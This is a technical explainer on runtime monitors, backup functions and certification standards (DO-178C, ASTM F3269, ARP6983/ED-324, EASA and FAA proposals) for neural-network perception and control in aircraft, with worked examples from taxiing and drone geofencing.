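The draft second edition of ASTM F3269 uses an "Input Manager" to catch bad inputs. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021) in *ASTM F3269*, it accepts both assured data, which the monitor may use directly, and unassured data, which the Input Manager must first validate and check for consistency. It could reject an altitude that jumps by 300 metres between two readings, or a position that stays frozen while the aircraft is moving. A wrong position that changes smoothly would pass both tests, so the Input Manager would need to compare it with a second source to catch the error.

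### Following a centreline with a camera

Taxiing shows how hard it can be to find a second source. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along the painted centreline of a runway. A camera on the wing sends 360-by-200-pixel images to a neural network with about 100 layers. The network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the line) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the line). A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

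The danger is that the aircraft rolls off the side of the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives two of the many possible causes: a malfunctioning controller that steers away from the centreline, and runway markings that aren't visible. A monitor that uses the network's estimate can catch the faulty controller, because the estimated cross-track error grows as the aircraft drifts. If the markings aren't visible, the estimate itself may be wrong, and the same monitor could calculate that the aircraft is on the centreline when it has left the runway.

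An independent signal must change when the aircraft moves sideways and must not depend on the camera image. A satellite position combined with a runway survey meets both requirements, and so does a record of the aircraft's accelerations since it was last at a known point. To check the heading error, the monitor can compare a compass reading with the runway's known direction. A second camera on the other wing would help if the first one broke, but not if snow covered the line.

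### NASA's rules for the camera network

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) analyses a prototype of this kind at NASA, using the X-Plane flight simulator. The monitor has 28 rules and reads its signals once a second. Several rules check the network for odd behaviour, such as outputs that freeze, jump about or exceed reasonable limits. These rules catch outputs that are obviously broken, but not wrong outputs that vary smoothly.

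Under another rule, an aircraft well to the right of the centreline must not point further right for more than ten seconds. The network estimates both the aircraft's offset and its heading. If the aircraft is 10 metres to the right and the network estimates an offset of zero, the rule appears to be satisfied. Ten seconds is also a long time. At 10 metres per second and a heading error of 3 degrees, the aircraft moves about another 5 metres towards the edge.

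He and Schumann added a navigation source such as GPS but don't treat its measurements as verified. Their rules compare the network's position estimate with those measurements only when the aircraft starts its run. Repeating the comparison along the runway would be the most direct test of the network, provided the navigation source was accurate enough.

The monitor can also switch between two networks. One is more accurate overall but slightly biased when the aircraft is left of the line, while the other does better there but makes larger errors far to the right. The rules therefore select a network based on which side the aircraft is on. But the monitor determines the side from the networks' outputs, so a large enough error could make it select the wrong network.

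Switching networks makes more sense when there is dirt on the lens. In simulation, a dirt patch in certain parts of the picture made the generally better network fail, while the other network was less sensitive to dirt. Conventional code can look for a blocked area without knowing where the centreline is. In a 2023 version of the paper, He and Schumann also let the monitor switch networks after 11 a.m. if the picture has been blurred for at least 10 seconds and the network it would switch to has been inactive for at least 20 seconds. These delays stop the monitor from switching back and forth, but an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second covers 100 metres with a blurred picture before the monitor can switch.

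He and Schumann write that the monitor assures that the chosen network performs safely. This claim is too strong, because the evidence for each network comes from simulated runs and both networks depend on the same camera. The rules tolerate short violations to avoid too many false alarms. He and Schumann report how the networks performed in different conditions, but not how often the monitor detected a dangerous error or intervened needlessly.

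### Why unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

A monitor can also check whether a picture resembles those in the training data. Koutsoukos presents such detectors in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* and lists airport pictures among the test data. One type uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy serves as a score for how unfamiliar the picture is.

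To interpret the score, engineers compare it with the scores of ordinary pictures that they kept out of training. If only 4 out of 1,000 ordinary pictures score as high as the new one, the new picture is probably unusual. This method, called conformal anomaly detection, lets engineers choose the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1 per cent and 30 pictures a second, a three-minute run down the runway would still produce about 54 false flags, so a practical monitor has to wait for several flags in a short time before it reacts.

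The detector measures how unfamiliar a picture is, which can differ from how dangerous the situation is. In He and Schumann's results, a network trained only on pictures taken at 9 a.m. kept the aircraft within 40 feet of the centreline more often around noon than in the morning, although the noon light was unfamiliar. After 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway, the system more or less stopped working. A sensitive detector might flag both the noon and the afternoon pictures, and would then stop the aircraft when it was performing best. A detector can also miss a failure, because a network can misread a picture that looks ordinary.

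He and Schumann's remedy was a rule that allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. A clock has the advantage of being independent of the camera. But shadows also depend on the season, the clouds and the runway's direction. The rule also allows taxiing for half an hour after the time when they report that performance drops.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes an automatic search in the X-Plane flight simulator for conditions in which Boeing's experimental taxiing system violates its specification. The search finds only conditions that the simulator can reproduce. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* describes a way to derive the assumptions that the network's outputs must satisfy to keep the aircraft safe. A monitor can then check these assumptions during operation.

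### Collins Aerospace's four monitors

For a demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, Collins Aerospace surrounded the learned software with monitors that use different kinds of information. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity from GPS to estimate cross-track error | Normally |
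| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | To recover after a temporary slowdown or stop |

A selector picks the monitor with the most confident estimate. Another program predicts where the aircraft would come to rest and commands it to keep normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated these two programs from formal specifications, with a proof that the programs match the specifications.

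The GPS and inertial monitors need regular corrections because small errors accumulate. A constant velocity error of 5 centimetres per second leads to a position error of 9 metres after three minutes, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared leads to one of 18 metres after one minute. The computer-vision monitor therefore resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor takes its starting value from one of the other two.

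These corrections also spread errors. Suppose the computer-vision monitor misidentifies a straight repair seam, 5 metres to the right, as the centreline. It passes the error to the GPS monitor, which may pass it to the inertial monitor. All three would then agree only because they share the same error, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the risk. One precaution is to reject any correction larger than the drift that could have built up since the last one.

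Collins tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning pictures and had to taxi at 4 p.m. Another was trained only on afternoon pictures and had to taxi at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Noon was therefore unsafe for the afternoon-trained network, although it was the best hour for the network in NASA's analysis.

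The tests show that the monitors can catch a bad network, but Cofer's slides don't give the number of runs, missed errors or needless stops, so they don't establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The tests he describes also degraded only the network, so they don't show what happens when the GPS signal is false or the computer-vision monitor follows the wrong line.

### How error bounds use up the runway

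A monitor with an imperfect estimate has to assume that the aircraft is in the worst place the error allows. Suppose a runway is 45 metres wide and the aircraft's wheels extend 3 metres to each side. The middle of the aircraft can then be at most 19.5 metres from the centreline. The monitor has to halt the aircraft before the estimated cross-track error exceeds

19.5 − sideways movement while stopping − error bound

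At 10 metres per second, with a delay of one second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft rolls 35 metres before it stops. If it points 5 degrees towards the edge, it moves 3.1 metres sideways in that distance. With a perfect estimate, the monitor can wait until the aircraft is 16.4 metres from the centreline before triggering braking. An error bound of 2 metres reduces this distance to 14.4 metres. After a long stretch on the inertial monitor alone, the bound is 10 metres and the distance falls to 6.4 metres.

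Slowing to 5 metres per second cuts the stopping distance to about 11 metres and the sideways movement to 1 metre. With the 10-metre bound, the limit rises from 6.4 to 8.5 metres. A better position estimate would help much more than slowing down.

### Checking a picture against the runway's shape

The calculation works only if the error bound is right, and a learned system may have to estimate its own errors. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway during a landing approach. For each coordinate, the network also estimates a standard deviation, the typical size of its error. These estimates were slightly too small on the validation images, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

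A 20 per cent error in σ matters most for rare events. If designers set the bound at 4σ and the errors follow a normal distribution, an error should exceed the bound in a given direction about once in 32,000 estimates. If the true spread is 20 per cent larger than σ, that rises to about once in 2,300.

The network's own σ is also unreliable in conditions it hasn't learned, where it can be confident and badly wrong. Valentin and colleagues therefore adapted a check that satellite-navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite. The computer knows the runway's real dimensions. It calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four corners, then works out where the corners should appear from there. In simplified notation, the mismatch is

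T = Σ (predicted coordinate − expected coordinate)² / σ²

The sum covers eight numbers, two for each corner. If T is too large, no aircraft position fits the picture, and the system rejects it. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When the team added an error of this size to the validation pictures, the values of T were clearly separate from the normal ones. The test used a single, large error, so it doesn't show how small an error the check can detect.

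The check can also miss many errors. The aircraft's position and attitude consist of six numbers, so the fitting step can absorb most patterns of error in the eight coordinates. If errors were equally likely in every direction, on average only a quarter of their squared size would show up in the mismatch, and the rest would look like a different position or attitude. With twelve known points instead of four, three quarters would show up. Valentin and colleagues point out that the check can't detect errors that are all perfectly correlated. A network that found a parallel runway of the same size would produce a perfect fit, though a satellite position would easily reveal the mistake.

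Increasing σ by 20 per cent also makes the check less sensitive, since it divides T by 1.44. With a limit of 9.2, which produces one false alarm in 100 pictures, a mismatch of 12 would fail before the change and pass afterwards, at 8.3. (Valentin and colleagues write at one point that larger estimates of σ keep the check more sensitive, which contradicts their formula. The final comparison in their printed algorithm is also reversed, so code that followed it would reject the pictures that fit best.)

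### When the planner can try again

Sensors usually leave some doubt about the aircraft's true state, which can lead to an accident if a planner keeps making proposals until the safety gate wrongly accepts an unsafe one. In the example from Wan and colleagues, a gate that wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe proposals has a 92 per cent chance of accepting at least one of fifty, if the errors are independent. If the same measurement error affects every proposal equally, trying again does not change the risk. Engineers therefore can't rely on the error rate for a single proposal alone when a planner keeps trying.

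To restore the guarantee, the gate has to approve a whole set of commands, as a barrier filter does. The low error rate must be the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. The planner can then choose from the set by any method. Wan and colleagues add that the planner must have no other route to the controls, and that a verified backup must take over if the planner outputs a command outside the set.

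One way to build such a set is to permit only the commands that are safe in every state the measurements can't rule out. If the aircraft could be anywhere between 10 and 16 metres right of the centreline, the gate permits a steering command only if it would be safe throughout that range. The uncertainty bounds have to cover all the quantities at once. If a state consists of 13 independent measurements and each has a 95 per cent chance of being within its bounds, there is only a 51 per cent chance that all 13 are.

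Letting a proposal skip the check when the planner reports high confidence defeats the purpose of the check, because wrong proposals with high reported confidence would pass every time.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any gate can achieve. Suppose a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another. In simplified form:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the gate permits something unsafe in the unsafe state, and β is the chance that it refuses the command in the safe one. δ measures how well the available data distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a repair seam looks exactly like the centreline and the camera is the only sensor, δ is 0. A gate that lets the aircraft continue 95 per cent of the time on the real centreline will then let it continue at least 95 per cent of the time on the seam. Better software can't change this, but the designers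 can add a sensor, keep the aircraft off runways with such seams, or permit only actions that are safe in both places.

### False signals

Interference can make any of these problems worse, because an attacker can choose the error. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, so the monitor can switch to another source or call the backup. Spoofing is harder to detect because the attacker sends imitation signals that produce a normal-looking but false position. The satellite check that Valentin and colleagues adapted can find one faulty satellite among several good ones, but it finds nothing wrong if an attacker imitates all of them consistently. Comparing the satellite position with inertial sensors can expose a sudden jump, but if the false position moves away by only 5 centimetres per second, the difference may look like ordinary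 inertial drift, even though it reaches 30 metres after ten minutes. A geofence monitor would then let the drone leave its permitted area while calculating that it was still inside. Cameras, radar altimeters and terrain maps can limit such an error, as long as the system doesn't keep correcting them to match the satellite position. Attackers can also fake the radio messages in which other aircraft report their positions.

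### Hazards that no sensor reports

An empty list of obstacles can mean that the way is clear or that the sensor couldn't detect anything. A monitor that treats both cases alike will let a drone fly at full speed into fog. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that perception software report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail. The monitor can then slow the drone down.

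The drone's maximum safe speed depends on its detection range. With the quadcopter's braking of 4 metres per second squared and delay of 0.4 seconds, a drone that detects cables at 20 metres can fly at about 11 metres per second and still stop in time. If rain reduces the range to 5 metres, the limit drops to a little under 5 metres per second.

This doesn't help with a cable that the sensor misses in perfect weather, because nothing prompts the software to report "unknown". Nagarajan and colleagues describe a procedure that can find some of these gaps before the flight. Designers list the conditions in which the complex function is supposed to operate, including speeds and sensor ranges. For each condition, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they have to add it or prohibit operation in that condition.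 The procedure can find the gap for cables only if somebody has thought to consider them.

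## What DO-178C requires and where learned software falls outside it

The monitor and the backup function protect an aircraft only if their code is correct. On a certified aircraft, engineers must show a regulator that it is, and they nearly always do so by following DO-178C. RTCA published the standard in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. The complex function needs the same kind of evidence if its failure could endanger the aircraft, and engineers can't produce all of that evidence for a trained network.

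### From the aircraft to a software level

How strictly DO-178C applies depends on how much harm the software could do. Engineers work that out earlier, using two documents from the engineering society SAE International, both revised in 2023. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A covers methods of safety analysis. The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do and how each function could fail.
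2. They classify each failure by its worst effect.
3. They look for the faults in the planned design that could cause it, and give each function, and then each piece of software and hardware, a design assurance level.
4. The software team follows DO-178C at the level it has received.
5. Engineers analyse the finished system to check that it meets the safety targets.

A function that pulls an airliner up before it hits the ground can fail by doing nothing near a hill or by pulling up for no reason. Doing nothing may be the milder failure if the pilots would normally see the hill anyway. A violent, needless pull-up could kill passengers who aren't wearing seat belts. The more serious effect determines the software level, so a function added purely for safety can still need very rigorous development.

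| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Discomfort or minor injuries, much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 26 | 2 |
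| E | No safety effect | None | none | 0 | 0 |

The limits are the usual ones for large airliners. An objective is something the team has to show, for example that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Level B has almost as many objectives as Level A, but fewer of them require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking. The number of objectives falls sharply at Level D, where the team tests the program against its high-level requirements but doesn't have to verify the code itself.

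### Level A does not mean one failure in a billion hours

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to the failure condition, such as losing all pitch control, and the whole system has to meet it. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software at any level, and it warns against using the levels as if they were failure rates.

Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware. If a flight control computer breaks down once in 100,000 hours, two independent ones will both break down in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than the limit. But if both computers run the same program, a programming error will affect them at the same moment, and there is no measured rate for such errors. In place of that rate, DO-178C uses the software level, which sets how much care developers must take. The industry has judged this an acceptable substitute, and a good service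 record supports that judgement, but nobody has derived a failure rate from the 71 objectives.

Software can also comply with DO-178C and still be unsafe if its requirements are wrong. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor reported a false angle of attack. The crashes killed 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements and the safety assessment behind them contained mistakes.

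### Tracing a requirement to the code and back

Suppose the system requirement is that the quadcopter must stay inside the geofence. The software team derives a high-level requirement from it, such as "hand over to the backup function when the remaining distance is less than the stopping distance". They then derive low-level requirements that are detailed enough to program from, including the formula for the stopping distance. Finally, they write the code and tests.

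At Level A, as Zietsman explains, engineers must be able to trace this chain in both directions. They check forward that every requirement has led to code and a test, and backward that every piece of code has a requirement behind it. Code without a requirement counts as extraneous, and the certification team has to deal with it even if it works. If a programmer quietly adds three lines so that the monitor tolerates a few extra metres in strong wind, the backward check exposes them. The team must then delete the lines or write a requirement for them, which the safety engineers can examine.

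Independence helps catch misread requirements. A programmer who has misread "height above the ground" as "height above sea level" will probably write a test with the same mistake, and the test will pass. A colleague who works from the requirement might notice the mistake.

### Coverage, worked on a three-input condition

Once the tests pass, the team measures how much of the code the tests exercised. DO-178C has three grades of this structural coverage. Level C requires statement coverage, which means the tests run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which means every decision comes out both true and false during testing. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests also show that each input to a decision can change the outcome by itself.

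Suppose the geofence monitor uses this condition:

switch to backup = invalid ∨ (closing ∧ near)

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". "Invalid" is true when the position data have failed their checks, "closing" when the drone is moving towards the fence, and "near" when the remaining distance is below the limit. The three inputs have eight combinations, and four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Invalid | Closing | Near | Switch to backup? |
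|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "closing" and have different outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for "near", and of tests 3 and 4 for "invalid".

Test 1 alone would give statement coverage, because it runs the line that calls the backup. For decision coverage, the team could add a flight far from the fence and moving away from it. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the formula, both of those tests would still pass, although the faulty monitor would stop the drone whenever it headed towards the fence, however far away it was. Test 2 finds the error, because the faulty code switches to the backup when it shouldn't.

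MC/DC still leaves gaps. If the programmer replaced the first "or" with an "exclusive or", which is true only when exactly one side is true, all four tests would still pass. But the code would leave the planner in control if the position data became invalid while the drone was near the fence and closing, which is probably the worst moment to do so. The four tests don't include that combination. With three inputs, a careful team would test all eight combinations. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and MC/DC is used because it can need as few as 11 tests.

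Coverage also doesn't reveal a wrong number. At 10 metres per second the drone needs 18.5 metres. If the code left out the delay and the position error and used 12.5 metres, tests at 5 and 50 metres would still pass and give full coverage. DO-178C therefore requires the tests to come from the requirements and to include values on either side of a limit. It uses coverage only to find what those tests left out.

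### Proof instead of testing

DO-333, the formal methods supplement that RTCA published with DO-178C, lets a team replace many reviews and tests with mathematical analysis, such as model checking or a machine-checked proof. For the geofence monitor, a proof could cover every combination of inputs and every distance the computer can represent, so it would expose both the "exclusive or" and the wrong limit.

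The team has to write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proven. If the proof concerns the source code, the team has to show that the compiler preserved the property in the program the aircraft runs. Some tests on the real computer are still necessary. The team can omit structural coverage if it instead shows that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or extraneous code. Airbus replaced some tests of small program units with proofs on the A380 before the supplement existed.

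DO-333 suits monitors, which are small and check precise conditions, but not every proof counts as certification evidence. To use NASA's proof of the Simplex pattern under DO-333, a team would have to connect the proof's model to the flight code.

### Where a trained network stops fitting

A camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft could have the same high-level requirement whether it uses a conventional program or a neural network, for example to report any aircraft within two kilometres. The difficulties with the neural network begin at the next level, the low-level requirements.

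No engineer can write low-level requirements for recognising an aircraft, as Pai showed with the No Entry signs. Developers instead collect labelled pictures, and much of what the network should do is defined only by those pictures. If all the gliders in the collection are white, the developers have in effect specified a detector for white gliders, though no one wrote or reviewed that requirement. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process.

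**Traceability.** A network may have millions of weights, and no single one of them detects gliders. Engineers could trace all of them to the requirement "report any aircraft", but they could do the same for a bad network. DO-178C has a category for numbers stored separately from the code, such as the settings for one model of engine, but engineers must verify that those values are correct, and a weight has no correct value to compare it with. Retraining adds to the problem because adding a few hundred pictures of gliders against snow may change every weight, including those that affect the detection of helicopters over the sea.

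The program that runs a simple neural network is short. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. One picture usually produces both positive and negative totals, so it exercises every statement and both outcomes of the program's only decision. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. It would do so even if the network's weights were random.

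**Unseen inputs.** Researchers have often changed a neural network's answer by altering a picture too slightly for people to see the difference, so Bezzecchi and colleagues go too far when they write that similar inputs get consistent responses. A conventional program's output can also change abruptly at a limit, but its engineers know where that limit is.

**Deployment.** Developers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small computer on the aircraft, often by rounding the weights. If the system reports an aircraft when the network's score exceeds 0.50, rounding the weights might change a score from 0.51 to 0.49. Bezzecchi and colleagues include such discrepancies among the concerns that need rigorous control.

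DO-178C still works for the code that does the network's arithmetic. Following it can show that the aircraft's computer runs the chosen network faithfully, but not that the network was a good choice. Formal analysis helps where the inputs are few and have a clear meaning, as in the Boeing collision-avoidance network that Collins analysed, but there is no formula a prover could use for whether a camera image contains a glider.

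The mismatch is much smaller at Level D, where a team doesn't have to trace the code to requirements or measure how much of it the tests cover. A network with clear high-level requirements and good tests might meet the Level D objectives with few additions.

### Learning assurance

EASA's proposed remedy is learning assurance, which it developed with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera-based systems for aircraft. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA wanted to shift attention to whether the data are correct and representative, and whether training on a sample carries over to real operation. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) describes learning assurance as a W-shaped process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. The W adds a second V for the learned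 part.

The team first defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as daylight, a range of heights and certain types of aircraft. It sets requirements for the data, collects and labels pictures to meet them, and sets some aside for testing. It trains the network on the rest, measures its performance on those it set aside, converts it for the aircraft's computer and measures again. The team has to keep configuration records that link the final network to the exact data and training run that produced it. Under EASA's guidance, it also has to give numerical bounds on how well the network generalises.

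Such bounds need a lot of data. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test pictures, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, they need 3 million pictures without a mistake. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so ten minutes of film may count as only a handful of independent pictures. The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test.

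Error rates per picture don't translate easily into risk per flight. Suppose a network misses an aircraft in 1 per cent of pictures and processes ten pictures a second. If the misses were independent, it would practically never miss an aircraft in every picture for five seconds. But if the aircraft stays in front of the same dark hillside, the network may miss it in every picture. Engineers therefore need to count missed encounters as well as missed pictures.

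This brings failure rates back into software assurance, after DO-178C had deliberately kept them out. In conventional software, engineers find errors and remove them. But a network that misses 1 per cent of aircraft may contain no specific error to remove, so engineers have to agree on an acceptable failure rate and design the rest of the system to be safe despite those failures. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on their planned standard, equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. It also classes a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, which makes sense only if a "correct" model can still make its permitted share of mistakes.

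### The planned standard: ARP6983/ED-324

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on machine learning since 2019. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) contains the committee's *Statement of Concerns*, which set out what a new standard would need. The standard will be numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

It supplements the existing documents. Engineers would still use ARP4754B and ARP4761A to determine the level. They would then group the model and the data processing it needs into a "machine learning constituent" and assure it as a unit. The constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of one. Learning assurance covers the training and the model, while DO-178C still covers conventional software.

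According to the draft that the committee presented in August 2025, the first edition covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic control equipment. Its limits are tight:

- The model must have learned from labelled examples before the flight and must not change in operation.
- The assurance level can't be higher than C. If the safety assessment gives Level A or B, engineers can't use the standard.
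- Information security and human factors are outside its scope.

These limits exclude much of the learned software that runtime assurance is supposed to make usable. Developers often train flight controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results, but the first edition doesn't cover this method. A controller that could crash a passenger aircraft would also start at Level A unless the design around it justified a lower level, which designers hope to do by adding a monitor. The camera systems fit the limits better, provided that their failure is classified as no worse than major.

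The schedule for ED-324 has slipped. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) reported that a symposium in April included a panel on the document titled "The first AI Standard is on its Way". In October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on how reinforcement learning would fit is due in June 2027.

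### EASA's proposals

EASA sorts AI systems by how much a person is involved. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system makes some decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. The agency's September paper also lists a Level 0, for processing information with no link to a decision. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. A Level 1 system could still have severe effects if it gave pilots dangerously wrong advice.

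On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA's page on the proposal, it responds to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems must be incorporated into aviation rules. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In a statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it is deliberately limiting how critical such systems may be at first and barring continuous learning in safety-related ones.

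None of this is in force yet. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to particular fields of aviation.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026, is more relevant to autonomous aircraft. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, which addresses two of the gaps in the other documents. EASA (2026) describes operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. The paper also covers symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules and would probably include programs like the one that chose between the road and the field with power lines. Consultation closed on 12 August. However, a concept paper is guidance for early projects, and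 even the final version wouldn't be a binding rule.

Until the rules exist, EASA can approve individual products through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a feature that the existing rules don't cover. The UK's regulator, the CAA, has drafted one for systems based on machine learning and states that the current specifications for small aeroplanes aren't adequate for such systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA initially accepts only applications in which the learned part is below Level B, and that a developer can't claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

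### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has so far issued no comparable rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* starts from existing certification processes and adds new methods only where those are clearly insufficient. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and limits early approvals to the fixed kind. It advises developers to start with low-criticality functions and says they can gain experience on uncrewed or experimental aircraft. The FAA also cautions against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it.

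The FAA and an applicant use issue papers to settle new questions about how a particular product can comply. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. The function is at Level D, since the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA accepted a means of compliance based on this evidence.

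The choice of example also made the task easier because a conventional algorithm exists, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they like and compare the network's output with it. With camera images, people have to label the right answers. The agreement therefore shows that the FAA's process can handle a neural network, but it leaves most questions about learned perception open.

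The FAA's case-by-case work lets it learn from real products, and EASA's method lets developers know earlier what they will have to prove. Under both, developers of more critical functions still have no settled route to certification. In June 2026, the US Department of Transportation's repository released *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a research project that ran until 2024. The report assesses runtime assurance among other methods and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. In July, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an overview in Military & Aerospace Electronics, still described both regulators as developing guidance by adapting established principles.

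### Has a regulator approved a learned function?

The best-known candidate is PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne. It uses cameras and a neural network to warn pilots about other aircraft, birds and similar hazards. Avidyne applied in December 2021 for approval at Level C to install it in a list of existing aircraft models, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. The FAA leads the process and EASA validates it at the same time.

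Forecasts of the first approval have repeatedly been too early. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would allow a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). By June 2025, the regulators had completed two of four audits of Daedalean's systems, and AIN (2025) expected certification by the end of that year. Soudain later said an AI-based traffic detector might be approved early in 2026 (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*).

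In January 2026 the defence company Destinus bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. In its announcement, Destinus (2026) calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate, aircraft or regulator, so the announcement is poor evidence of an approval. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced an approval for PilotEye by October 2026. The FAA and Collins have agreed on a method of showing compliance, a step that a developer must complete before getting an approval.

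Some aircraft already fly with learned software. Small camera drones use it to avoid obstacles, generally under limits on where and how they may operate and without DO-178C evidence. The X-62A uses it under military authority, with safety pilots aboard. Even approval of PilotEye or the altitude function would not settle how to certify a learned controller, because both only advise a pilot.

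## How much certification credit runtime assurance can earn

A learned controller that could crash a passenger aircraft starts at Level A, and nobody can yet produce Level A evidence for a neural network. Developers hope the regulator will require less evidence about the controller if it is paired with a verified monitor and backup function. Engineers call this reduction certification credit. It ranges from full credit, where the regulator would require no evidence about the controller itself, to none, where the monitor would make the aircraft safer but would not reduce the evidence required.

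### ASTM F3269

The main industry standard for runtime assurance is F3269, from ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft. The first edition was *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). Its drafters assumed that nobody would certify the complex function, and ASTM expected the practice to become one acceptable way, though not the only one, to show compliance.

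The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer contains that prediction. It may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems, and it lets the monitor check the complex function's output as well as the aircraft's behaviour. It also aims to let developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. ASTM (2026) still listed this edition in May 2026.

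The standard requires four verified components around the complex function. ASTM calls them the Input Manager, the Safety Monitor, the RTA Switch and the Recovery Function. They correspond to input assurance, the monitor, the decision logic and the backup function. Of the 32 numbered requirements, these matter most for certification:

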